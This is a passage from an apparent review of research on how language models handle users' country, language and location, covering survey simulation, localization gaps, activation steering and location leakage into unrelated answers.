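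Like the map studies, this comparison has no control to show whether Jordan's gain depended on the name "Jordan". Wang tested whether the country name matters by putting the wrong country in respondents' profiles. The answers then matched the respondents' real country less well than when no country was named, so the model was using the name. But they did not clearly match the named country any better than the real one, perhaps because the rest of the profile still pointed to the real country.

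Models built for a particular language did not do better. Jais, an Arabic model, had a forecast score of −0.022 for the Arabic-speaking countries, while the four large models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. The Russian and Hindi models also trailed GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Jais and the Russian model have only 8 billion parameters, so their size may explain their results more than their local training does.

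### How refusals affect the scores

Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions, against 97% for GPT-5.4. Most of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic, the language of some of the countries that gained most. The scores leave out missing answers, so Gemini's 20% might have been higher or lower if it had answered everything. Gemini answered 86% of the questions when playing a role, so its results for different wordings also cover somewhat different questions.

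The study counts refusals as missing, along with hedged answers that set out several positions, so coverage has to be read alongside alignment. Higher coverage is not always better behavior, though, because a refusal can be a reasonable response when a user mentions their country and asks for the model's view on a moral question.

### Answers more uniform than the population

To simulate a population, researchers give a model descriptions of many individuals and collect an answer for each. The answers vary much less than real people's do, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes as a consistent finding in this field.

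Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, traced part of the loss of variation to instruction tuning. The models received short descriptions of WVS respondents from 12 countries, covering their age, religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the respondents' answers, so a ratio of 1 means a realistic spread. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22. Supervised fine-tuning cut it to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

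The loss was smaller for the five Western countries than for the other seven. The base model's ratios for the two groups were nearly the same (1.21 and 1.22), but after fine-tuning they were 0.81 and 0.43. Ziaei also trained some models on WVS answers. The most accurate of these predicted 57.9% of answers correctly but kept only 11% of the real spread for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western countries.

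A model can be accurate even when its answers vary little, because the most common answer is often the safest guess. Always giving each country's most common answer would have been right 63.2% of the time, with no variety within any country. Some loss of variety is therefore unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per person. Ziaei calculated that ideal guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31% of the spread on average, so the result for Nigeria was worse than necessary.

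Making the model's choice of words more random hardly helped. At the highest setting Ziaei tried, the most accurate model changed only 3.7% of its answers. Asking for percentages works better. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had models either give one answer for a described person or estimate the probability of every option. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on WVS questions, estimating probabilities reduced the mismatch between the model's overall distribution of answers and the real one from 0.274 to 0.037, where 0 means identical. A forecast in percentages also avoids the floor that limits single answers, because it can be split between options, such as 70% yes and 30% no.

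### Personas built from survey answers

Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tried to correct both the Western default and the lack of variety. They first placed answers from Gemma 4 31B on the cultural map. The model's answers as a "typical human" fell among the Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country, but consistently not far enough. Many of the 2,000 answers they drew for each country fell on the same few points, while real respondents spread widely across the map.

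Their alternative gives the model real people's values in place of a country's name. To simulate Moldova, for example, they:

1. drew a sample of Moldovan WVS respondents;
2. turned each respondent's answers to the map's ten questions into short sentences beginning with "You";
3. gave the model one person's sentences at a time and recorded the probability of each option on a new question;
4. averaged these probabilities over the sample.

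A sentence saying that someone opposes homosexuality could lead the model to treat that person as conservative about everything. Abels and colleagues therefore had their sentences worded to discourage such inferences, and versions without this precaution gave less accurate results.

The tests covered 12 models and 35 other WVS questions in ten countries, nine of them at the edges of the map. In most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted national averages better than a country's name or a demographic profile did. The improvement was largest for countries such as Ghana, which narrowed their gap in accuracy with the United Kingdom. Adding nationality improved demographic profiles a lot but value personas only slightly.

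The answers still varied too little, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities. The usual method is to raise the temperature T, which flattens a distribution but also tends to pull its average toward the middle of the scale. They added a factor that restores the average:

q_k ∝ p_k^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

Here p_k is the model's original probability for option k, r_k is that option's number on the scale, and q_k is the adjusted probability. A computer finds the value of β that returns the average to where it began. The following invented example uses a five-point scale and T = 2:

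| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 4% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 3.74 | 0.73 |
| Higher temperature only | 5% | 11% | 26% | 41% | 17% | 3.53 | 1.05 |
| Average restored | 3% | 8% | 23% | 44% | 22% | 3.74 | 0.99 |

Abels and colleagues set T for each question using human answers to the other questions. The adjustment brought the variety of answers close to that of real populations and left the predicted averages unchanged. However, it uses no new information about the respondents, so it can produce the right amount of disagreement without identifying who disagrees. They caution that their method does not imply accurate predictions for individuals.

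It also requires survey answers from people in the country. A researcher who wants to estimate responses to a new question may have them, but a chatbot whose user says only "I am from Ghana" does not. Even for the researcher, simpler methods may be enough. On 41 of 42 questions in Wang's European data, averaging the real answers of neighboring countries estimated a country's level better than the main model did. Abels and colleagues compared their personas only with other ways of prompting a model, not with averages like these.

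### Why an accurate average can misdescribe a person

One question Ziaei used was whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. The lowest possible answer is only 2.44 points below that average, so a spread this wide means some people answered well above 6. A forecast of 3 would be close to Kenya's average but would misdescribe both the Kenyans who reject such violence completely and those who often accept it. Ziaei's most accurate model made a different mistake by answering 1 for every respondent in every country.

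Countries differ less in their values than such forecasts might suggest. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three large survey datasets, including WVS answers from 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and rejected strong claims that culture determines a person's values.

Models exaggerate the importance of a country when they understate how much people within it differ. Suppose nationality accounts for 20% of the variance in people's answers, and differences between people from the same country account for the other 80%. If a model keeps the differences between countries but halves the standard deviation within each one, the variance within countries falls to a quarter, from 80 to 20. Nationality then accounts for half of the total, 20 out of 40. Chen and colleagues found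 this kind of exaggeration in WVS answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, for country and for other personal details.

The models were also compared with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people of the same country, age group, sex, education and type of settlement. The table predicted 38.8% of individual WVS answers correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 23.6% when giving a single answer. The model had the same details about each person, so it used them less effectively than a simple count would.

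Wang most directly separated accuracy about countries from accuracy about individuals. Adding the country's name to a person's age and gender raised the typical correlation between the model's national averages and the real ones from −0.03 to 0.52. Within a country, the typical correlation between the model's answers and those of the individuals it was imitating was at most 0.028 in every main test. A simple statistical model given five demographic details reached 0.21.

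Wang also compared asking a model to play a person with asking it to predict that person's answer. For the one model that answered reliably in both wordings, the average correlations within countries were effectively the same, at 0.027 and 0.029. The advantage Wedgwood and colleagues found for forecasts may therefore apply only to national answers, though Wang's models were much smaller than theirs.

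Predicting an individual's answers takes far more information than a country or demographic profile provides. Ziaei cites an earlier study that gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with its participants. The models reproduced the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own two weeks later.

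## Experiments that add a statement of where the user lives

When asked in Japanese about the color of a pumpkin, GPT-4o answered "orange". When the question also specified Japan, it answered "green", the usual color of pumpkins there. The model could produce the Japanese answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens and introduced the term "explicit–implicit localization gap" for it. Its test provides the comparable scores that the LocQA retest by Mor-Lan and colleagues lacked.

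### Language and country in a two-by-two grid

The test covers Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Each question has two possible answers, one of them American. The questions come from four collections:

- Names: "Which of the following names is most likely to be my name?", with options such as Sergey and Bill.
- Cities: where the user most likely lives, with options such as Chicago and Istanbul.
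- Customs: questions that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote about food, drink, traditions and laws, such as whether rakı or whiskey is the most common alcoholic drink "around here".
- CulturalBench: questions from an existing test of cultural knowledge, with the country names removed.

Every question has four versions. For Turkey, they look like this:

| | Without the country | With the country |
|---|---|---|
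| English | "In which city do I most likely live?" | "I live in Turkey. In which city do I most likely live?" |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The same statement and question in Turkish |

An answer counts as correct if it fits the country being tested. The gap compares two of the four versions:

gap = accuracy in English with the country − accuracy in the local language without it

The researchers tested seven models, all now old. They asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, because models often favor an option for its position in the list. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

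| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 | 35 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 | 20 |
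| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 | 16 |

Larger models had smaller gaps. The average gap was 35 points for the smaller Gemma model and 22 for the larger one, and 37 points for the smaller tuned Llama model and 20 for the larger one. The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya in Bengali, even though Aya's developer built it to be multilingual.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 47% to 100% on questions about cities when the prompt included the country, but only from 74% to 88% on CulturalBench. A model needs no knowledge of Turkish culture to choose Istanbul over Chicago once a user has said "I live in Turkey". Cities and names make up 60% of the test, so the averages probably overstate how much telling a model where the user lives would improve an answer about customs.

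Some of GPT-4o's gap comes from sensible refusals to guess. When the prompt didn't say which country the user lived in, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. A model has no good way to tell which city a stranger lives in, but a refusal still counts as not matching the local answer.

### The gap is not a measure of American bias

For the United States, both versions in the comparison are in English, so that column shows the effect of the statement alone. Adding "I live in the United States" raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points, whereas a model that already assumed an American user would have gained little.

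The results are clearer in a version of the test with five options, one from each country. Without a stated country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American answer to English questions 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. With the country stated, it did so 85% of the time. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is spoken in too many places to indicate just one. When they asked the same model in English for a recipe for "a local dish", one of its answers was ribollita, a Tuscan bread soup.

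Gemma therefore had no strong American default on these questions. The gap measures how much stating the user's country helps, and it can be large whether the model otherwise assumes the United States or picks almost at random.

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used creative writing prompts from the same study and found a stronger Anglophone default. They compared the internal activity behind each response with typical patterns for 22 countries and regions. When the prompt gave no country, 33% of responses were closest to the United States and 27% to the United Kingdom. As on the cultural map, every response has a closest country or region, even a story with little local detail.

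### Separating the language from the country

For the other four countries, the gap compares two conditions that differ in both the language and the statement of where the user lives. A model that reads Bengali badly would have a large gap even if "I live in Bangladesh" had no effect. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) describes a similar problem with comparing accuracy across languages, because the result reflects both the model's general skill in a language and how easily it retrieves local knowledge through that language.

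A better comparison keeps the question in the local language and adds only a clue to the country. Veselovsky and colleagues came close to this by putting a single word before each question. For Turkey, the word was "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye). The gap fell from 28 points to 14 on average across the seven models and the four countries other than the United States. For Aya in Bengali, it fell from 68 to 28.

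The language stayed the same, so about half of the gap came from missing context, not from the model reading the language poorly. The added word gave away the answers to some city questions, because "Istanbul" can be both the clue and the answer. In a few cases it made no difference, such as Llama 3.1 70B's answers for Bangladesh and Russia. Still, people who mention lira or a local dish in a real question may already be giving the model much of the context it needs.

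For most models, stating the language in the prompt, with a sentence such as "I am currently speaking Turkish", worked nearly as well as stating the country. Five of the seven came within about four points of the accuracy they reached when the prompt gave the country, or exceeded it. The two small Llama models gained only 6 and 9 points, compared with 31 and 34 when the prompt gave the country. Most of the models could evidently link a language to a country, but often did not do so when the question was written in that language without naming it.

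The prompt's language matters more for some kinds of knowledge. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tested models on taarof, the Persian etiquette of ritual politeness. Switching the prompts from English to Persian raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's by 33 points. Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models but lowered Llama 3's accuracy by 12 points. Taarof depends on particular Persian phrases, so Persian prompts may have helped the models retrieve the custom as well as identify the country.

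### More similar and more stereotyped stories

Stating where the user lives has drawbacks in open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each with and without the user's country. They used another model to turn each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

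| Model | Similarity without the country | Similarity with the country |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.333 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.301 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.298 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4o | 0.317 | 0.324 |

Similarity rose for every model, though only slightly for GPT-4o. Some increase is unavoidable, because 30 stories set in Turkey will share more places, foods and names than 30 stories that could be set anywhere. The score cannot show whether the plots also became more alike.

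To measure stereotyping, the researchers had GPT-4o judge which of two texts relied more on clichés about the culture, or declare a tie. When Gemma 2 9B wrote the texts, GPT-4o chose the one written with the country stated in 13% of comparisons in Bengali and 40% in English. It chose the other text in about 1% or fewer.

The same judge also rated the texts written with the country stated as more faithful to the culture, by 27% to 8% in Turkish, for example. A kite story that never mentions Turkey can't be a cliché about Turkey or a faithful portrait of it, so both results may reflect how much local detail the stories contain. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with readers from those countries but did not run one.

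Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, tried to separate local details from the rest of the story. Five models wrote children's stories on 125 topics for each of 193 nationalities. The researchers trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text, then removed the words most closely tied to each nationality until the classifier could no longer tell the stories apart.

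Only 9% to 17% of the vocabulary had to be removed, depending on the model. The remaining text shared more word sequences across nationalities than the original stories did, which suggests that the models had inserted local names, foods and places into a common template. For 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, the words that marked the nationality were offensive on average.

*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) found a similar pattern in 11,800 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for 236 countries. In most of them, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. Both studies show that naming different countries did little to vary the plots. They do not show that naming a country made the plots more alike, because neither compared these stories with ones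 requested without a nationality.

### Copying an internal state to find where the answer changes

Veselovsky and colleagues also looked inside Gemma 2 9B to find where a country or language affects its choice. The model processes text through 42 layers. After each layer, every token has an internal state, a list of numbers that the next layer updates. The last token's state after the final layer determines the probabilities of the next token.

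*Activation patching* copies a state from one run of the model into another. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. The model reads an English question about a common local name, with the options "1. George" and "2. Sergey", and answers "1".
2. It reads the same question in Russian, with the options labeled A and B. The researchers save the last token's state after one layer.
3. The model reads the English question again, but the researchers replace the last token's state at that layer with the saved one.
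4. They record how the answer changes and repeat the procedure for the other layers.

The labels help show what the copied state contained. If the model outputs "B", the state already contained the finished answer to the Russian question. If it outputs "2", the state changed the choice to Sergey, but the label still came from the English prompt.

Copying an early state had little effect, because later layers read the English prompt again and overwrote it. Copying a very late state produced the letter. In between, the probability of "2" rose sharply at layer 23 and dropped at layer 30.

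In a second experiment, both prompts were in the same local language and only one included "I live in" followed by the country. This isolates the effect of the statement, which the headline gap does not. The effect appeared at the same layers as in the first experiment and was stronger. This suggests that the language and the statement affect the choice in the same part of the model, and that the language is the weaker signal.

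However, the copied state may not represent a country. In the paper's example, Sergey is the second option in both prompts, so a state that encoded only "choose the second option" would produce the same result. Ruling this out would require reversing the order of the options in one of the two prompts.

### Steering without stating the country

*Steering* adds the effect of a stated country directly to the model's internal states while it writes, so the prompt does not have to mention the country. The researchers first collected states from prompts that included the country and led to the local answer. They then collected states from the same prompts without the country, where the model chose the other answer. The difference between the averages is the steering vector, v:

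v = average state with the country − average state without it

new state = old state + α × v

The number α sets the vector's strength. Suppose a state had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average state was (3, 1) with the country and (1, 2) without it. The vector would be (2, −1). With α = 2, it would change a state of (0, 3) to (4, 1).

Veselovsky and colleagues made three kinds of vector: one from English prompts, one from translated prompts and one from the name questions alone. They used the layer and strength that worked best for each country, so the results may be somewhat better than they would be in practice. The "steered" column gives the range across the three vectors for Gemma 2 9B.

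| Questions | Language only | Steered | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 74–90% | 100% |
| Names | 55% | 68–77% | 91% |
| Customs, written by o1-preview | 48% | 58–62% | 84% |
| CulturalBench | 74% | 78–80% | 88% |

Steering closed more than half of the gap on cities but much less on customs, and the gain on CulturalBench was within the margin of error. Stating the user's country worked better than steering on all four collections.

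The vector from the name questions also worked on the other three collections, and vectors from English prompts worked in other languages. This supports the idea that the model uses some of the same internal processes to adapt different kinds of answers to a place. Small differences between the vectors' scores are unreliable, though. In the 2025 preprint by Veselovsky and colleagues, the three vectors scored 67% to 80% on cities, and they ranked in the opposite order from the published version.

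### Moving away from America or toward Turkey

Every two-option question has one American answer, so a vector that only pushed the model away from American answers would score well for the other four countries. This possibility matters most for what the researchers call a universal vector. For Russia, for example, they averaged the vectors for the other countries, and the result raised accuracy from 53% to 69%. For American questions, the universal vector worked best when they subtracted it, as one would expect if it mostly pushed the model away from American answers.

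With five options, avoiding the American answer still leaves four to choose from. The averages for the five countries were:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Language only | 29% |
| Universal vector | 44% |
| Vector for the country | 54% |
| Country stated | 87% |

The vectors therefore do more than steer the model away from the United States, but they specify a country much less precisely than a sentence does. The France vector raised accuracy for France only from 23% to 31%.

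The sample texts have the same weakness, with steering producing examples from the right region but the wrong country. With the Turkish vector, a request for a traditional dance produced the dabke, which the model itself described as Levantine, and a request for a local dish produced a Syrian dip. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. GPT-4o nevertheless rated the steered texts more faithful than those written with a stated country in four of five languages, and less stereotyped in four of five.

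Steering also lowered Gemma's scores on unrelated tests, by 2 to 4 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Even the American vector lowered both scores, so part of the damage probably comes from changing the model's internal states in any way.

Other studies that steer a model by changing its internal state give mixed results. Khanuja and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break that state into features that people can often interpret, such as one for olives and olive oil. They strengthened the features typical of a country and compared the output with what the model wrote when the prompt said "I am from" followed by the country. For Gemma 2 9B, two judge models preferred the steered text for cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%. The steered text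 also mentioned rarer customs and objects. Steering improved results further when the prompt already gave the country, which suggests that stating the country leaves some of the model's knowledge unused.

*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) steered models with vectors for languages instead of countries. This raised accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points and lowered it in some settings. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that cultural steering worked best in the deeper layers, which fits the patching results for Gemma. It also found that the direction for local culture was nearly independent of the direction that carries over knowledge from English, so a developer might be able to strengthen one without weakening the other.

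### Whether the missing answer was there all along

Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that models contain local knowledge that the language of a question often fails to bring out. In terms of the formula in the first section, the error comes from the assumed context rather than the local knowledge. The evidence is good for their own questions, where average accuracy was between 76% and 90% when the country was stated, but those questions only required the model to pick the right answer from two, which is easier than producing it.

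*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It asked models to identify a user's background and to answer a question that depended on it, such as which unit of measurement to use. After one cultural cue, the models identified the background about 80% of the time, but their choice of unit improved much more slowly. Stating the background narrowed the difference for every model except Llama.

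Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, examined what models internally associate with a culture. Their method, Culturescope, is a form of activation patching that copies the internal state behind a model's answer into a second prompt, which has the model list related items. In one example, the model answers "Zakynthos" when asked for the most popular domestic vacation spot in Greece, and the resulting list includes other Greek islands, but also Turkey and Istanbul.

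The researchers applied the method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured to what extent items distinctive of one culture also appeared in the lists for another. The lists for neighboring cultures overlapped unevenly, with many items distinctive of China appearing for South Korea. Selecting the right country may not be enough if the model already associates it with items from a neighboring one.

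Ethiopia and the Indian state of Assam overlapped less with other cultures. Yu and colleagues think this is probably because the models had little distinctive knowledge of these places to confuse. Consistent with this, the models were less accurate than average on multiple-choice questions about such cultures, and the wrong answers of two of the three did not significantly favor a dominant culture's answers.

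Culturescope also provides some evidence that models have knowledge they do not use. The questions already named the country, yet the models answered fewer than half correctly, and an extra sentence identifying the culture changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. When the researchers read items from the model's own internal states and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose by 2 to 6 points. This unused knowledge accounts for only a small part of the models' errors.

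### Recognizing a god and naming one

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, make the strongest claim that models hold cultural knowledge without expressing it. They tested 18 open models on 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god, in ten cultures from Greek to Finnish and Chinese. They measured the same knowledge in three ways:

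| Test | What it requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal probe | A simple classifier reads the model's internal state for a sentence containing the god's name and predicts the culture | 79% |
| Multiple choice | The model picks the culture's god from ten gods with the same role | 67% |
| Free answer | The model names the god | 26% |

A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 60%, about 19 points lower than one that used the models' internal states. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well internally but lose the distinction between them when generating text.

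A simpler explanation for the scores is that recognizing a name is easier than recalling it. The probe's sentence contains the name, as in "Ukko embodies the role of the supreme sky god", so the model only has to recognize Ukko as Finnish. To answer freely, it has to recall "Ukko" from the description. People often recognize a name they could not have recalled, and this doesn't mean that the right answer was suppressed. Multiple choice also supplies the name, which may be why the largest Gemma model scored 95% there but only 43% in free answers.

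The wrong answers do not point to a dominant culture either. When a model got a question wrong in all five wordings, the first words of its answers matched only 1.1% of the time. If the model had been defaulting to Greek gods instead of the Finnish one, "Zeus" should have kept appearing. A similar substitution did occur in the multiple-choice test, where 49% of the errors on Roman gods were the Greek equivalent.

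Every free-answer question named the culture, as in "In Finnish mythology", so these failures did not come from a model guessing the wrong context. The study therefore supports the idea that models can recognize more than they can produce, but it does not show that stating a country would help them produce the missing answer.

The prompts named the culture in both languages, so the models did not need the language as a clue to the context, but it still affected which names they produced. They were 24 points more accurate on Greek gods in English than in Greek, and 7 points more accurate on Chinese gods in Chinese than in English. The 7-point difference is small, since two sets of English prompts about Mesopotamian gods differed by 4 points. Counting an answer as found if it appeared in either language scored 8 points higher than the better language alone. Some of the explicit–implicit localization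 gap may likewise come from how well a model retrieves a fact in each language.

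## When location is supplied but irrelevant

A product that has the user's location can attach it to every request, including those that have nothing to do with place. *Location leakage* occurs when the answer to such a request mentions that location. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking ChatGPT to put a pelican costume on a dog in a photo. The resulting picture included a large sign for "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives. ChatGPT said this was partly because Willison had mentioned the town before. Models often explain their own output wrongly, but the summary of past chats that ChatGPT added to each new conversation did include the town.

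### Leakage in five models

A 2026 experiment measured leakage for users in 193 countries, using 52 creative writing prompts and 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time". The researchers paired every prompt or request with every country, producing 10,036 creative and 19,300 open-ended answers for each model and method.

The location appeared in a profile block at the start of the user's message, in the system prompt, or in both. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the name of the user's country, or any word of more than three letters from that name. Mentions of other countries, such as Monaco for a user in Turkey, did not count.

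*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike models' answers are, includes the same request for a metaphor. Its sample answers mostly call time a river, and a few call it a tapestry. For a user in Egypt, "Time is a river running through Egypt" would be a leak under this rule, but "Time is the Nile" would not. (Both lines are invented.)

The table gives the share of open-ended answers that leaked the location.

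| Model | Profile block | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3% | 21.6% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2% | 12.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.1% | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.3% | 12.2% | 10.3% |

For four of the five models, the profile block caused more leakage than the system prompt. The difference was largest for Claude, at 16.0% with the profile block and 3.8% with the system prompt. Giving Claude the location in both places caused less leakage than the profile block alone, which suggests that the effects of the two placements don't simply add up. GPT-5 nano's figure for the combined placement covers only 5,363 answers, so it is less comparable with the rest.

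The two placements also differed in wording. The block listed the location as a field in a profile, while the system prompt described an assistant "for a user located in" the country. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gives better evidence that placement itself matters. It put an unrelated secret in the prompt, asked for a story, and tested whether the story revealed which of two candidate secrets was the right one. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the score for every model, from 42% to 56% for GPT-5.4.

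Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, partly because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. For several models, jokes of three or four paragraphs revealed it about as often as stories did.

### How large the increase is

The leakage experiment's headline result is a 793-fold increase for Llama, from 0.04% with no location to 31.7% with the location in both places. However, the baseline is only 8 answers out of 19,300. Without rounding the baseline, the increase is about 765-fold, and chance variation in a count of 8 could put it anywhere from roughly 390-fold to 1,770-fold. The increase of nearly 32 percentage points is a more stable measure.

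The baseline is also low because the experiment appears to check each answer for one assigned country, even when the prompt does not name that country. Suppose a model with no location names some country in 8 of every 100 answers. Across 100 requests and 193 assigned countries, the expected number of matches is 8, the number observed. Mentions of any country would then have risen from 8% to at least 31.7%, or about fourfold. The larger ratio still fairly measures how much the profile raises mentions of one particular country, but it does not mean that Llama almost never named a place without the profile.

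The reported leak count for Llama with the profile block, 1,714, does not match the reported rate of 22.29%, since 22.29% of 19,300 is about 4,302. A count of 1,714 would be 8.9%, making Llama's rate with the block the lowest of the five instead of the highest. The appendix repeats the percentage without explaining the difference.

The instructions may also have encouraged leakage. The system prompt included the instruction to "avoid being generic", and the easiest way to make a story less generic is to set it in a specific place. When the prompt also includes a user profile, the user's country is the obvious choice. Repeating the test without that instruction would show how much of the leakage it caused.

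The method also misses leaks in other ways. The software would miss a story set in Istanbul with a hero called Mehmet unless the text also included the word "Turkey". The researchers cut each answer to 500 characters, so a country named later in a long story would not count. Matching country names catches only a few of the local words that Bhatt and colleagues removed from their stories, and it misses any change in plot, values or themes.

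Accidental matches, by contrast, inflate the measured rates. "Islands" counts as a leak for a user in the Solomon Islands but not for one in Fiji, and "united" could count for several countries. The low baseline suggests that such matches were rare for Llama. On balance, the rates probably understate how often the location affected the answers, at least under these instructions.

### A profile that says "Unknown"

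The researchers also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". They report that leakage was still up to 72 times the baseline and conclude that the profile's format affects the output even when the profile contains no location.

Here the software searched answers for the word "Unknown" instead of a country name. If it ignored capitalization, it would count a story about a journey into the unknown. A fair baseline would be how often the same word appears in answers when there is no profile, rather than how often country names do. If the baseline used was again 0.04%, a 72-fold increase would be only about 3% of answers, which ordinary uses of the word might explain.

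The conclusion that an empty profile makes models write about places could still be right, since details such as a house number also changed models' answers in the placebo tests described earlier. To show this, the researchers would have to count all the places in the answers. Either way, developers can easily avoid the problem by leaving out the location line when they have no location to enter.

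### Which countries leak most

Leakage occurred across the continents but was somewhat concentrated in Oceania. On a scale where 1 is average sensitivity, Oceania scored 1.20 for Gemini with the location in both places and up to 1.62 for Claude with it in the system prompt. Oceania has few countries, and two of them have "Islands" in their names, so the matching rule may have contributed to the higher scores.

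A country's leakage was almost uncorrelated with its GDP per person (0.05) and internet use (−0.06). Countries where more people have higher education had slightly less leakage (−0.17), but this accounts for only about 3% of the variation. This differs from the defaults in LocQA, which favored locales with many speakers. One possible reason is that a small country's name is a more distinctive detail for a story than "the United States", but the experiment did not test this.

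### Training models to ignore the location

The researchers tried to remove leakage by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They paired a request from a user in each of the 193 countries with the same neutral answer, which named no place, to teach the models to treat the location as irrelevant.

| Model | Answers tested | Leakage before | Leakage after | Change in percentage points |
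|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38,600 | 13.74% | 13.56% | −0.18 ± 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | 96,500 | 12.80% | 12.88% | +0.08 ± 0.15 |

Neither change is distinguishable from zero. Qwen's increase of 0.08 points is well within the margin of error, although the researchers say the model "actively resisted" the training. They also conclude that the behavior is built into the models' original weights and that light training cannot remove it.

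That is a lot to infer from one training recipe and two small models. Training on tens of thousands of answers that never name the user's country would normally change, at least slightly, how often a model names it. A technical fault would also produce rates this close together, for instance if the added weights were not active during the test. Showing that the training changed the answers in some other way would rule out such a fault.

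Success would have caused a different problem, because a model that learned to ignore the location everywhere would go back to giving Australians the wrong emergency number. The training data would need to include both requests where the location matters and requests where it doesn't, so that the model could learn to tell them apart.

### When a user would welcome local detail

Leakage is clearly a fault when it changes something the user specified, as the sign in Willison's picture did. It can also reveal more than the user intended. Someone who asks for help with an anonymous post may not notice that the draft names the country they live in.

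It is less clear whether a bedtime story should reflect the user's location. Without a stated country, the story may lean American or British, as Khanuja and colleagues found. A parent in Accra might prefer a story set in Ghana. That story counts as a leak in the experiment, although it corrects the default criticized in the earlier tests. But the same parent might tire of the setting if every story that week used it.

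*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people which answers they preferred to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored details about the person, and the other did not. The profiles could include country of residence, along with age, work, hobbies and much else. The instructions for using these details came in three strengths:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with personal details | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
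|---|---|---|---|
| Use them only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People liked personal details less as the instructions became more insistent. Even with the most cautious instruction, they preferred the details only slightly. The study deliberately used pairs in which the details had made a large difference, so these percentages do not describe ordinary requests. Preferences were also unstable. When ten participants repeated some of the comparisons three days later, they made the same choice 68% of the time.

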